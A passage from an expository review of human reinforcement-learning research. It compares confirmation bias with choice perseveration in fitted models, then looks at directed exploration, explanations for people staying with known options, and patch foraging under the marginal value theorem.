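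Kentaro Katahira drew attention to this error in 2018. Sugawara and Katahira, who later ran the avatar study, showed in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (2021) that the opposite error also occurs. They simulated learners who had no habit of repeating choices but learned at a rate of 0.5 from outcomes that supported their choice and 0.2 from outcomes that didn't. When they fitted a model with perseveration and a single learning rate to these learners' choices, the estimate of φ was wrongly positive. When the simulated learners had the reverse bias, the estimate was negative, as if they avoided repeating choices.

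Even in simulations with full feedback, where the results of both options are shown, perseveration still looked like a confirmation bias when the model didn't include it. Perseveration is therefore a more serious challenge to the experiments with full feedback than a wrong starting value is.

### A model with both mechanisms

The hybrid model estimates both mechanisms together. It has one learning rate, α_c, for outcomes that support the choice and another, α_d, for outcomes that count against it. It also keeps the choice trace and its weight, φ, from the perseveration model. Setting φ to 0 leaves only biased learning, and setting α_c equal to α_d leaves only perseveration. If the model works as intended, any difference between the learning rates is bias that perseveration doesn't explain.

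Sugawara and Katahira tested 143 people online in a task based on Palminteri and colleagues' from 2017. Everyone made 192 choices with feedback on the chosen symbol only and 192 with feedback on both. When the researchers fitted a model with biased learning and no perseveration, they found the usual bias in both conditions. The bias shrank but stayed significant when they added a first-order perseveration bonus, and it disappeared when they used a choice trace instead. With full feedback, the model with a choice trace and no learning bias fitted best of the six they compared. With feedback on the chosen symbol only, it did about as well as the hybrid model and better than the rest.

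This may explain why the 2017 study had favoured biased learning. Its authors had considered perseveration, but only in the first-order form.

When Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed the 2017 data, the bias also disappeared among the 20 people who had seen only the chosen symbol's result. Among the 20 who had seen both symbols' results, the overall confirmation bias was smaller but still significant, although the difference was not significant for either the chosen or the unchosen symbol alone. Sugawara and Katahira concluded that perseveration mainly drove behaviour in both groups, but the evidence for this is weaker in the group that saw both results.

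Sugawara and Katahira found no such effect in the data from Niv and colleagues, whose 16 participants had learned faster from bad outcomes than from good ones. The difference in learning rates was about the same in the hybrid model, and φ was close to zero, so perseveration can't explain every finding of unequal learning rates. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that the forced choices in Niv's task may have weakened the influence of past choices.

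Palminteri (2023), in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, applied the same method to more data and reached a different conclusion. The reanalysis covered four published papers, including Sugawara and Katahira's, with 363 people and 126,192 trials. Adding a choice trace significantly reduced the confirmation bias, but the bias remained significant in most of the nine experiments and in the combined data. Palminteri concluded that the bias is a robust feature of human learning.

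### A bias in learners who have none

Both conclusions assume that the hybrid model separates the two mechanisms correctly. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, tested this with data from the same four papers, which they count as ten experiments. They fitted a model with perseveration and a single learning rate to each participant's choices, then used each person's estimates to simulate 1,001 sets of choices in the same task. The simulated choices had realistic perseveration but no learning bias, so the hybrid model's estimates of α_c and α_d should have been equal on average.

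The model showed a significant confirmation bias in nine of the ten experiments, and in all ten when Vidal-Perez and colleagues divided the difference between the learning rates by their sum. The model also underestimated φ, so its estimate of biased learning included part of the habit.

One cause is the method that all four papers used to estimate parameters, which combines a person's choices with assumptions about which values are likely. For φ, researchers assumed a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. This pulls the estimate for a strongly habitual person towards 0, so other parameters have to account for the remaining repetition. In further simulations based on the hybrid model, this method underestimated φ by 0.29 on average and overestimated the difference between the learning rates by 0.031.

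Vidal-Perez and colleagues then removed those assumptions and chose the parameters that made each person's choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. This reduced the false bias in the simulated people but did not eliminate it. Maximum likelihood gives accurate estimates on average only with more data than these experiments collect. In simulations based on the full-feedback task from 2017, a false bias remained detectable until a simulated person had made about 7,000 choices, compared with about 100,000 under the original method. People in these experiments typically make between 200 and 400 choices.

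The hybrid model's errors mostly make perseveration show up as confirmation bias. When the simulated people had a confirmation bias and no perseveration, their bias did not show up as perseveration. Strong habits also distorted the estimates more than a tendency to avoid repetition did. In one simulated population, φ ranged from −10 to 8 and averaged −1, so people tended to avoid repeating choices overall. The hybrid model still estimated a confirmation bias of 0.04, because the false bias among the habitual people outweighed the smaller opposite error among the others. A group that does not perseverate on average can therefore still show a false confirmation bias.

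Whether a confirmation bias appears also depends on the form of the model. Sugawara and Katahira found no confirmation bias in their full-feedback data with a hybrid model that had four learning rates, two for each symbol. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found a significant bias in the same data with a version that had two learning rates in total.

### Testing against the false bias

Since no realistic experiment is long enough to remove the false bias, Vidal-Perez and colleagues estimate its expected size and test whether people's measured bias is larger. For each experiment, they simulate habitual people with equal learning rates, as before, and fit the hybrid model to the results by maximum likelihood. They draw 10,000 random groups of simulated people, each the same size as the real sample, and calculate the average false bias in each group. If fewer than 5% of the groups have an average at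 least as large as the real sample's, perseveration alone is unlikely to explain the measured bias.

They applied the test to the difference between the learning rates, α_c − α_d, and to a normalised version, (α_c − α_d) / (α_c + α_d). Learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1 differ by 0.2, as do rates of 0.6 and 0.4, but the normalised difference is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. The normalised measure depends only on the ratio of the two rates, which also determines how far someone overestimates a familiar option in the long run.

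| Source of the data | Experiments | Significant difference | Significant normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Palminteri and colleagues (2017) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chambon and colleagues (2020) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Sugawara and Katahira (2021) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 4 |

The bias was significant on both measures in only three experiments: the full-feedback experiment from 2017, one of Lefebvre's and one of Chambon's. But when all ten were combined, it was significant on both (p < 0.001). The abstract of a later version of the paper, also titled *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, again describes some of the biases as fragile and others as robust, including across studies.

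Participants in the experiments that failed the test may still have been biased in how they learned. Several of these experiments had only 20 to 35 participants, and a small bias is hard to detect in a group that size. But both of Sugawara and Katahira's experiments also failed, even though they were the largest of the ten, with 143 people.

The remaining bias also seems modest. Vidal-Perez and colleagues estimated a pooled difference of around 0.1 between the learning rates. If the average learning rate is 0.4, the value they used in some of their simulations, the two rates would be 0.45 and 0.35. By the long-run formula, a person would then treat an option that pays half the time as if it paid 56% of the time, compared with 71% for the average rates in Lefebvre's second experiment. Biased learning may therefore do less to keep people on a familiar option than the early estimates suggested.

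### Looking for a difference in behaviour

Finding a pattern of choices that only one mechanism could produce would avoid many of these problems with fitting. Palminteri and Lebreton proposed three signs of confirmation bias: a strong preference between two equally good options, slow adaptation when the better option becomes the worse one, and a preference for a risky option over a safe one with the same average payoff.

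In Vidal-Perez and colleagues' simulations, simulated people who chose partly out of habit but had equal learning rates also showed the first two. Habit could therefore explain some of the behaviour that earlier studies linked to biased learning. Examples are the strong preferences for one of two equally poor symbols in Lefebvre's experiment, and the trouble that people with a larger measured bias had when payoffs swapped in the 2017 experiment.

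Simulated people who perseverated preferred the safe option, so a preference for the risky option counts against perseveration. But this preference appeared in the simulations only when the learning bias was larger than people's usually is, and someone who both perseverates and has a learning bias might not show it. An ordinary taste for risk would also produce a preference for the risky option.

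Katahira suggested a statistical sign of biased learning that requires no learning model. After a person chooses the same option twice, researchers measure how the two results affect whether they choose it a third time. Suppose someone learns at a rate of 0.5 from wins and 0.1 from losses. A win on the second choice leaves half of the option's earlier value in place, while a loss leaves 90%, so the first result should matter less when the second is a win.

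Sugawara and Katahira looked for this pattern in their own data and did not find it. Vidal-Perez and colleagues report that finding it would not have distinguished perseveration from biased learning. In a simulated task where one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the pattern appeared in people with equal learning rates, whether they tended to repeat their choices or to avoid repeating them.

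A proposed new task has four options, whose payoffs follow bell curves that differ in average and variability. People first make 50 choices in each of two pairs and see both options' payoffs every time. Each pair has one option that averages 2 and another that averages 1. The better option is the more variable one in the first pair and the steadier one in the second. People should soon choose the better option in each pair most of the time.

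A person with a confirmation bias will overestimate the options they choose, because they learn more from good surprises than bad ones, and underestimate the options they reject, because there they learn more from bad surprises. Both errors grow with the size of the surprises. The table shows the values at which the expected rises and falls in the person's estimates balance, assuming they always choose the better option and have learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1.

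| Option | Standard deviation | Average payoff | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, variable | 1 | 2 | 2.44 |
| Chosen, steady | 0.5 | 2 | 2.22 |
| Rejected, steady | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Rejected, variable | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |

In the second phase, people choose between options with the same average and see no results. Someone with a confirmation bias should prefer the variable option when both averages are 2, and the steady option when both are 1. Someone who likes risk should prefer the variable option in both cases. Someone who chooses out of habit and has equal learning rates should have no preference on average, since they will have chosen the two options in each new pair about equally often.

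Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested this design only in simulations. If people show the predicted preferences, that would be good evidence of biased learning, but not of underexploration, because people in the first phase see every result, so they have nothing to gain by exploring.

### How habit hides an interest in information

Leaving perseveration out of a model can also hide directed exploration, as the earlier example with an information bonus showed. Daw and colleagues found no evidence that people favoured uncertain slot machines, possibly because none of their three choice rules had a term for perseveration.

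In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, Chakroun and colleagues (2020) gave 31 men the same kind of four-armed task on three days. Participants made 300 choices each day, after taking a placebo, a drug that raises dopamine or a drug that blocks some of its effects. The researchers compared eight models, and the best in every session had both an uncertainty bonus and a first-order perseveration bonus. They also report that this model gave the best account of Daw's original data. People in the 2006 study may therefore have explored in a directed way that the original analysis did not detect.

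For one man, whom Chakroun and colleagues present as representative, perseveration added an estimated 4.11 points to the value of the machine he had just chosen. Uncertainty added an estimated 1.34 points to a machine's value for each point of standard deviation in his belief about its payoff. If two machines had the same expected payoff, he would therefore favour switching to the other machine only when its standard deviation was more than 4.11 / 1.34 = 3.1 points greater.

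Compared with the placebo, the drug that raises dopamine reduced directed exploration by 2.8 percentage points and had no clear effect on perseveration. It did not significantly change how often the men switched machines, so a study that counted only switches would have missed the drop in directed exploration.

Tuzsus and colleagues later found that the uncertainty bonus remained when they replaced first-order perseveration with a choice trace, with a median of 1.32 points per point of standard deviation. But their human data came from Chakroun's placebo session, so this is a check on the earlier analysis, not a replication in a new sample.

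They also compared the men with 30 recurrent neural networks, programs whose internal state carries information from one choice to the next. They had trained the networks on similar tasks to maximise reward. The networks earned about as much as the men but behaved differently.

| Median | Men | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials with a switch | 31.5% | 14.5% |
| Perseveration bonus (points) | 9.7 | 16.6 |
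| Uncertainty bonus (per point of standard deviation) | 1.32 | −0.23 |

The networks seemed to avoid uncertain machines slightly, even after the model accounted for perseveration. Some of this apparent avoidance may be perseveration that the choice trace did not capture, since the model predicted the networks' choices about equally well without an uncertainty bonus. The networks earned as much as the men while staying with known machines much more, so a low rate of exploration in this task is not by itself evidence of a mistake that reduces earnings. The men's extra exploration may have helped them find better machines sooner, but it also led them to spend more time on poor ones.

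### Other processes that look the same

Perseveration and biased learning are not the only explanations for repeated choices. Vidal-Perez and colleagues list several others:

- People may lower their estimate of the unchosen option whenever the chosen one does well, which widens the gap between them.
- People may learn more slowly once payoffs seem stable, so that it takes many bad results to change their minds.
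- Learning may be noisy, and a random error in an option's favour makes a person more likely to choose it again.
- Choosing an option may make people like it more, as seemed to happen in the avatar study.

Their test compares people only with habitual learners whose learning rates are equal and constant. A significant result is therefore evidence against that explanation, but one of these other processes could still have produced it.

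Working memory is another possible confound. Anne Collins argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 that a mixture of short-term memory and a habit-like process can explain much of what researchers usually attribute to reinforcement learning. Someone who remembers only the latest result from each option will behave as if their learning rate were 1. If they sometimes forget that result and fall back on habit, the fitted learning rate will probably be lower, even though they never keep a running estimate of value. A researcher could then mistake forgetting for slow learning.

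Unlike a wrong starting value, perseveration can also seriously distort comparisons between people, because people vary so much in how habitual they are. Vidal-Perez and colleagues give the example of a report that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learn less from bad outcomes. If people with the disorder learned normally but were more habitual than the comparison group, the hybrid model would still estimate a larger learning bias for them.

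### What to check in a claim about fitted parameters

A study that reports either a learning bias or perseveration should use a model that allows for both perseveration and unequal learning rates. The perseveration term should cover more than the last choice, since Sugawara and Katahira found a bias that remained when the model included a bonus for repeating the last choice but disappeared when it included a choice trace, which also reflects earlier choices. A study of directed exploration needs a perseveration term for the same reason.

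The researchers should also have simulated people with known parameters and shown that their method recovers them. These simulations need as many trials as the real experiment and parameter values like those of its participants. Sugawara and Katahira ran such a check, and the hybrid model passed. But they set φ to 1.5 for their simulated habitual learners, while Vidal-Perez and colleagues later estimated an average of 2.43 for the full-feedback experiment from 2017. The false bias grows with φ, so a method that works for moderately habitual people may fail for strongly habitual ones. One parameter can be hard to recover even when the others are not, as τ was in Tuzsus and colleagues' model.

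A model can fit better than the alternatives and still describe behaviour badly. To check for this, researchers can simulate choices from the fitted model and compare them with what people did, including how often they stayed after wins, after losses and after a change in payoffs. Tuzsus and colleagues' best model predicted somewhat more switching than either the men or the networks showed, so it did not fully account for their tendency to stay.

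It also helps to know whether the result holds under other reasonable assumptions about starting values, likely parameter values and the number of learning rates. If it doesn't, the data aren't enough to tell the explanations apart.

Even when a parameter is well measured, researchers can show that someone exploits too much only by simulating the task with the estimated habit or bias and comparing the resulting choices with those of the optimal policy. The same φ that keeps a person on a failing option after a reversal may not reduce their reward in a task where the first good option stays good.

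## When is staying with a known option reasonable?

Researchers have defended people who stay with a known option in four ways. People may hold beliefs that make exploring seem less useful than it is. They may lack the memory or time to explore well. Biased learning may protect them from their own random choices, and evolution may have favoured a tendency to stay because staying usually works well. Each defence accounts for some apparent mistakes, but none fully explains why people show so little interest in information even when experimenters have described the whole task to them.

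### Expecting payoffs to change

Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, reanalysed the choices of the 451 people who played Steyvers and colleagues' four-armed games. Each arm's chance of giving a reward stayed the same throughout a game, and the experimenters had told participants so. The models Zhang and Yu tested still generally predicted people's choices better when they assumed that people expected these chances to change.

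In these models, a person believes that an arm keeps its chance of paying from one choice to the next with probability γ, and otherwise gets a new one at random. Before each choice, the arm's expected payoff is therefore

γ × (payoff expected from its results) + (1 − γ) × (payoff expected from an untried arm)

The best-fitting γ was 0.81, so people behaved as if an arm changed about once every five choices.

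This belief can make exploring look pointless. In the earlier example with 40 choices left, someone with an arm known to pay 70% of the time should try an unknown arm with a uniform prior, because the break-even value is 0.81. But if the person trusts the known arm to stay the same and thinks the unknown one changes, with γ = 0.81, a good result is only weak evidence about the unknown arm's later payoffs. The break-even value then never rises above about 0.63, which is below the known arm's 70%, however many choices remain.

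Given that belief, the person is right to stay. But if the unknown arm is actually stable, staying earns them less on average. Even a crude plan, choosing the unknown arm until it fails once and then returning to the known arm, would average 28.3 successes in 40 choices, compared with 28 from the known arm alone.

The same belief also encourages switching. Suppose an arm with a uniform prior pays three times and then fails. Someone who thinks the arm is stable expects 0.67 from the next draw. Someone who expects changes, with γ = 0.81, expects 0.52 and would leave it for an arm that pays 60% of the time. They would also return more readily to an arm they had abandoned. If an arm fails on its first trial, someone who thinks it is stable continues to expect 0.33 from it, but after ten choices of other arms, someone who expects changes would expect 0.48.

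In the data that Zhang and Yu analysed, people explored more than the optimal policy would and sometimes left an arm straight after a success. Zhang and Yu attribute the extra exploration to people's belief that the arms' payoffs can change, so this belief is a better excuse for needless switching than for staying too long.

Zhang and Yu also found signs that people plan only partly ahead. Their best model combined the belief in change with the knowledge gradient, a rule that values each draw as if it were the last chance to learn. In these games, the knowledge gradient matched the optimal policy more than 90% of the time when both started from correct beliefs. Planning one draw ahead is therefore a sensible way to save effort here, but it can't explain much overexploitation either.

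People may not plan even that far. When Zhang and Yu fitted each person separately, a rule that usually takes the best-looking arm and otherwise picks at random predicted choices almost as well as the knowledge gradient. That rule predicted choices better early in a game, when information is most useful, and worse later.

### Expecting little from untried options

People may also be too pessimistic about options they haven't tried. Guo and Yu (2018), in *Why so gloomy?*, had 107 students play 200 games, each with 15 choices among four options, presented as an ice-fishing contest on four lakes. Fishing holes gave a fish 67% of the time on average on two of the lakes and 33% on the other two. Before fishing on a lake, students read whether fish were abundant there and how much the holes varied. They also saw how many fish ten attempts had produced at each of 20 spots.

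At the end of each game, 32 of the students estimated the chance of success at the holes they had never tried. Their estimates were significantly too low on three of the four lakes and did not differ significantly between lakes. The students seem to have made little use of what the experimenters told them.

Pessimism about untried options can keep people on a known option even when switching has a higher expected payoff. On one of the rich lakes, a hole that had given one fish in two attempts had an expected payoff of 0.63, while an untried hole had 0.67. A well-informed person would switch even if they placed no value on gaining information. Someone who believed equally firmly that untried holes succeed a third of the time would value the tried hole at 0.38 and the untried one at 0.33, and would stay.

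Guo and Yu show that pessimism about payoffs can raise earnings when people choose partly at random. In their simulations, the optimal policy earned most when its initial estimate of the average payoff was correct. Learners that used a form of softmax, which makes choices partly random, earned most when their initial estimate was too low, and the best initial estimate was lower still if they also expected payoffs to change.

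This is probably because people with low expectations are less likely to choose untried arms at random. In Guo and Yu's version of softmax, the chance of choosing an arm is proportional to its estimated value raised to a power. With a power of 6, someone who values one arm at 0.8 and three untried arms at 0.67 chooses the good arm 49% of the time. If they value the untried arms at 0.4, they choose the good arm 96% of the time.

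Pessimism of this kind helps only because the person chooses inconsistently. Someone who could follow the optimal policy would do better with accurate expectations. Given how the students chose, they would have earned more if they had been more pessimistic. Guo and Yu suggest that the students may have been compromising between earning more and holding accurate expectations about the lakes.

The cause of the low estimates is also unclear. Students reported only on holes they had avoided, and they may have avoided them because they already expected few fish there. Guo and Yu reply that this would not explain why the underestimate was larger on the rich lakes. But if students gave roughly the same low estimate everywhere, for any reason, the underestimate would be largest where fish were most abundant.

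### Limited memory and effort

Even people with accurate beliefs may stay with an option because choosing well is demanding. Samuel Gershman argued in 2020 that people perseverate because a detailed policy, one that specifies different actions for different situations, is hard to store. Gershman and Lai (2021), who applied the same analysis to people with schizophrenia, explain that someone with limited capacity must give up some reward to keep the policy simple, so they tend to act the same way across situations.

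*Policy complexity* has a precise meaning in this theory. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* defines it as the average of log(P(a|s) / P(a)), where P(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and P(a) is its probability across all situations. Someone who always does the same thing has a policy with zero complexity. The best policy within a given limit is

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a) + log P(a))

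This is the softmax rule with an extra term that favours actions the person takes often. Suppose someone chooses A 80% of the time overall but is now in a situation where A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.6. With β = 5, ordinary softmax gives A a 38% chance of being chosen. The extra term multiplies the odds of A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises that chance to 71%. A choice trace has much the same effect, but here the extra term is part of the best policy for someone with limited capacity.

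The theory applies most directly when people face several situations. An ordinary bandit game has only one situation, so repeating a choice doesn't make the policy simpler unless each record of past results counts as a separate situation. The extra term depends on how often a person takes an action overall, whereas a choice trace gives more weight to recent choices.

Lai and Gershman (2024) report evidence for several of the theory's predictions in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. But most participants fell short of the best trade-off between reward and complexity, so capacity limits were not their only source of error. They add that people may also perseverate for reasons other than capacity limits, such as motor habits.

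Limited capacity could also lead people to avoid an option because they know too little about it. Abir and colleagues, in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, tested this with 194 people, who received no reward for individual choices. Each round had four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards. On every trial, a person chose between two of the tables and turned over a card. The round could end any time after the first ten trials. The person then had to say which deck at each table had more cards of a particular colour, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

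People usually chose the table they were less sure about, which is a good way to learn. But on about 22% of trials, their combined uncertainty about the two tables was so high that they tended to choose the one they knew better. When people had not visited the tables for a while, forgetting instead made their choices more random.

Abir and colleagues suggest that avoiding uncertainty saves people from long deliberation. They could not test this directly, because high uncertainty also makes a choice harder, which affects how long it takes. Their evidence is that people were slightly faster when they repeated a choice, and that those who repeated choices more also avoided uncertainty more.

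It is doubtful that avoiding uncertainty helps people learn. People who avoided uncertainty more did better on the final questions, but they were also more inclined to seek it out the rest of the time. Among people equally inclined to seek it out, those who avoided it more did worse. Avoiding uncertainty may still be reasonable if it makes choosing much easier, but the experiment did not measure how much effort it saved.

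Limited memory is also a weaker justification for staying with a known option in some bandit experiments than in this one. The games that Zhang and Yu analysed, and those in Guo and Yu's study, showed each arm's past successes and failures on the screen.

### Protection from random choices

Biased learning can raise earnings by making the better option easier to identify. In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) simulated learners with and without a confirmation bias, all of whom saw the results of both options after every choice.

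In one example, the better option paid 65% of the time and the worse one 35%. A learner with a learning rate of 0.25 for every outcome estimates these values correctly on average. If the rate is 0.35 for outcomes that support its choice and 0.15 for the rest, a learner that keeps choosing the better option comes to value it at about 0.81 and the other at about 0.19. Both estimates are wrong, but the gap between them is about twice the true gap, which raises the chance of choosing the better option from 82% to 96% when β = 5.

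The biased learner's advantage depends on how randomly it chooses. Over 1,024 choices, Lefebvre and colleagues compared the best biased learner with one that kept an accurate average of each option's results. When both always chose the option with the higher estimate, the accurate learner earned about 0.2% more. The biased learner earned 1.6% more at an inverse temperature of 10, and 5.5% more at 3.3, where choices are much more random.

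Too much bias does harm because it can make a false belief permanent. For a learner who always takes the option with the higher estimate, this can happen once the ratio of the two learning rates is above

√(p₊(1 − p₋) / (p₋(1 − p₊)))

where p₊ and p₋ are the better and worse options' chances of paying. For options that pay 60% and 40% of the time, the critical ratio is 1.5. Learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1 have a ratio of 3, so a learner with those rates could go on preferring the worse option despite seeing every result from both. Rates of 0.45 and 0.35, which match the pooled difference that Vidal-Perez and colleagues estimated, have a ratio of only 1.3.

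Bias also makes learners slower to adapt after a reversal. Suppose the 65% and 35% options swap, and the learner at first keeps choosing the old favourite. With a learning rate of 0.25 for every outcome, the average estimates favour the newly better option after three choices. With rates of 0.35 and 0.15, the average estimates move towards 0.56 for the old favourite and 0.44 for the other option, so the old favourite stays ahead. The learner would need a run of unusual results or a random switch to change their mind.

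Nevertheless, in tasks with one or three reversals, noisy learners with a suitable confirmation bias earned more overall than unbiased ones, because they gained more between reversals than they lost after them. In the 2017 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, more biased people did worse after payoffs swapped, but that result covered only the choices after the swap, so the two findings are compatible.

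Lefebvre and colleagues also simulated that experiment, using each participant's level of noise. Most participants' learning rates were close to the ones that would have earned the most. But the model used to estimate those rates had no perseveration term, so it probably overestimated the bias.

These simulations are evidence that biased learning can help, but not that underexploration can, because the learners saw both options' results. When learners see only the results of their own choices, the benefit of biased learning depends on how often the options give good outcomes. The table applies the earlier long-run formula to learning rates of 0.15 for good outcomes and 0.05 for bad ones. It assumes that the learner has tried both options many times and that β = 5.

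| Chances of paying | Biased estimates | Chooses better option (biased) | Chooses better option (unbiased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 0.56 and 0.25 | 83% | 73% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.82 and 0.67 | 68% | 73% |
| 90% and 70% | 0.96 and 0.88 | 61% | 73% |

When both options pay often, the biased learner overestimates both so much that they look nearly the same. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, ran simulations with the same learning rates and chances of paying. A lone biased learner earned more than an unbiased one when both options paid rarely. When both paid often, it earned less, and a stronger bias reduced its earnings further. In the intermediate case, the bias gave a lone learner no advantage. Biased learners did better in larger groups, where they could see the results of one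 another's choices.

### Letting learners evolve

If staying is useful in most environments, evolution might have favoured it. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) tested this in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* by letting simulated learners compete. They compared perseveration with positivity bias, the tendency to learn faster from good outcomes than from bad ones.

In the 2024 preprint of the study, Hoxha and colleagues simulated the evolution of populations of 1,000 learners. Each learner made 160 choices between two options and saw only the results of its own choices. Learners differed in their two learning rates, inverse temperature, perseveration weight and choice-trace rate. After each generation, the 5% that had chosen the better option least often left no descendants, while the 5% that had chosen it most often left two each. Each simulation started from random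 parameter values and ran for 200 generations. They repeated it 100 times for each environment.

The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with each tendency. Unless otherwise noted, learners faced eight pairs of options in turn and made 20 choices for each pair.

| Environment | Positivity bias | Perseveration |
|---|---|---|
| Options pay 95% and 5% | 100% | 84% |
| Options pay 75% and 25% | 100% | 36–52% |
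| Options pay 55% and 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Options pay 55% and 5% | 100% | 52% |
| Options pay 95% and 45% | 36% | 80% |
| Two pairs, 80 choices each | 100% | 100% |
| 32 pairs, 5 choices each | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reversal in 160 choices | 100% | 0% |
| 7 reversals in 160 choices | 96% | 0% |
| 31 reversals in 160 choices | 0% | 0% |

Positivity bias evolved reliably in every stable environment except the one where both options had high reward rates, as the long-run formula would suggest. It also usually evolved despite occasional reversals. The reversals in the table came at regular intervals. When their timing varied, positivity bias evolved in 52% to 100% of runs with one or seven reversals and, as with regular intervals, in none with 31.

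Perseveration, the tendency to repeat past choices, evolved most often when the better option was easy to identify or when learners had a long time to benefit from finding it. Hoxha and colleagues explain that repeating a choice helps only after a learner has found the better option, and can do harm before then. Whenever the options reversed in value, populations evolved the opposite tendency, to switch after repeating a choice, which probably helped them anticipate the next reversal.

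Whether perseveration evolved also depended on the starting conditions. In another set of runs, with options that paid 75% and 25% of the time, it always evolved if every parameter began at zero and never did if the population already had a positivity bias. The two tendencies may therefore partly substitute for each other.

These results conflict with the idea that people stay because they expect payoffs to change. Payoffs reversed 31 times in 160 choices, or about once every five choices, which is roughly the rate Zhang and Yu's participants seemed to expect. Neither positivity bias nor perseveration evolved when payoffs changed that often. Swapping the payoffs of two options isn't the same as replacing a payoff at random, but people who expected such frequent changes would have little reason to develop either tendency.

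The simulations also don't show that human habits evolved this way. They use selection to find parameter values that work well within one family of learning rules. None of the simulated learners could explore deliberately, by giving a bonus to uncertain options or taking account of how many choices were left, so an optimal policy might have beaten even the winners.

### Weak interest in information when the task is fully described

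Hudja and Woods fully explained their task to participants. Even so, when two arms were tied and participants had last chosen the better-known one, they switched to the other less than 20% of the time. Two arms were tied if, for example, one had one success and one failure and the other had three of each.

Expecting changes does not explain this. It makes information less useful, but someone with no interest in information would still choose the less-known arm about half the time.

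Pessimism explains only a little. A person who starts out as if each arm had already failed once, contrary to what the experimenters said, would value the less-known arm at 0.40 and the other at 0.44, because they have fewer results to correct the false belief about the less-known arm. With β = 5, they would still choose the less-known arm 44% of the time. Learning more from good outcomes (at a rate of 0.45) than from bad ones (0.35) has even less effect. Averaged over the possible orders of results, the person would value the less-known arm at 0.55 and the other at 0.57, and would choose the less-known arm about 48% of the time.

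Perseveration alone could produce the observed rate. A bonus of φ = 1.4 for the last choice would reduce the chance of picking the less-known arm from 50% to 20%. Whether people's behaviour on ties is reasonable therefore depends largely on whether it is reasonable to repeat the last choice out of habit.

The best argument for staying with a known option is that it saves effort and costs little. In Hudja and Woods's example with two choices left, starting with the less-known option yields 1.050 successes on average, compared with 1.028 for starting with the other. At 50 cents per success, the difference is about one cent, though it is larger earlier in a game. Staying with a known option may also protect people from the effects of their own random choices, as Hudja and Woods's simulations suggested.

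But that protection isn't needed when the options are tied, because someone who switches loses only the ease of repeating a choice. The evolutionary simulations also give the habit little support. When learners had 20 choices per pair and the options were rewarded 75% and 25% of the time, perseveration evolved in at most about half the runs.

Saving effort is a weaker reason to stay with a known option when staying means giving up more. In Boyce and colleagues' game, players often kept the safe $8 when trying the urn first was worth 75 cents more on average. Each round had only two choices, so players had little to remember or plan, and they made the mistake on the first choice. Pessimism about the urn or general caution remains a better explanation than saving effort.

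## Do people stay too long outside bandit tasks?

In a bandit task, a person who switches gives up only the payoff of the arm they leave, and an arm's payoff doesn't fall because they keep choosing it. Leaving a job, a relationship or a route to work, however, usually takes time or money, and some of these get worse the longer a person stays. In experiments with these features, people tend to stay too long, but usually not by much, and often for reasons that have little to do with information.

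Biologists study a simple case called patch foraging. An animal feeds in a patch where the food gradually runs out. At some point it does better to travel to a fresh patch, even though it eats nothing on the way.

### The marginal value theorem

Eric Charnov worked out the best time to leave in 1976. According to his marginal value theorem, foragers should leave when they expect less from the next harvest than they would earn on average in the same amount of time:

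leave when E[next harvest] < ρh

Here ρ is the average reward per second across the whole environment, including travel time, and h is the number of seconds a harvest takes. The product ρh is the opportunity cost of one more harvest.

In *Chronic and Acute Stress Promote Overexploitation in Serial Decision Making*, Lenow, Constantino and colleagues (2017) had people pick apples from trees on a screen. A new tree gave about 10 apples at the first harvest, and each later harvest gave about 88% as many apples as the one before. Each harvest took 3 seconds. Moving to a new tree and picking its first apples took 6 seconds in some orchards and 12 in others. The table leaves out the random variation between trees.

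| Harvests per tree | Apples from the next harvest | Average per 3 seconds, short trips | Average per 3 seconds, long trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.64 | 4.42 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 6.67 | 4.77 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 6.56 | 4.92 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 6.38 | 4.96 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 6.16 | 4.93 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 5.93 | 4.85 |

With short trips, a person should leave after four harvests, because a fifth would bring 6.0 apples, while moving on brings an average of 6.67 in the same time. With long trips, the average is lower, so a person should harvest each tree six times.

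Leaving a tree is not exploration in the bandit sense, because every new tree comes from the same mix and a person who already understands the orchard learns nothing useful by moving. Someone who stays too long therefore gives up reward, not information. Biologists call this overharvesting. Lenow and colleagues call it overexploitation, though it isn't in the strict sense.

### How long people stay at a tree

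Sara Constantino and Nathaniel Daw developed the apple task in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (2015). People adjusted how long they stayed in a patch as the opportunity cost changed between blocks. A rule that estimates the average reward from past rewards and uses it as the threshold for leaving explained their choices better than the standard theory of incremental learning.

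People therefore respond to the right quantity. In a conference talk, *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time*, Wolfe likewise concludes that the theorem describes human behaviour well in basic laboratory tasks. But people's thresholds tend to be too low. In *Humans adapt their foraging strategies and computations to environment complexity*, Harhen and Bornstein (2022) cite several studies, including Constantino and Daw's, in which foragers, from rodents to humans, stayed longer than the theorem prescribes.

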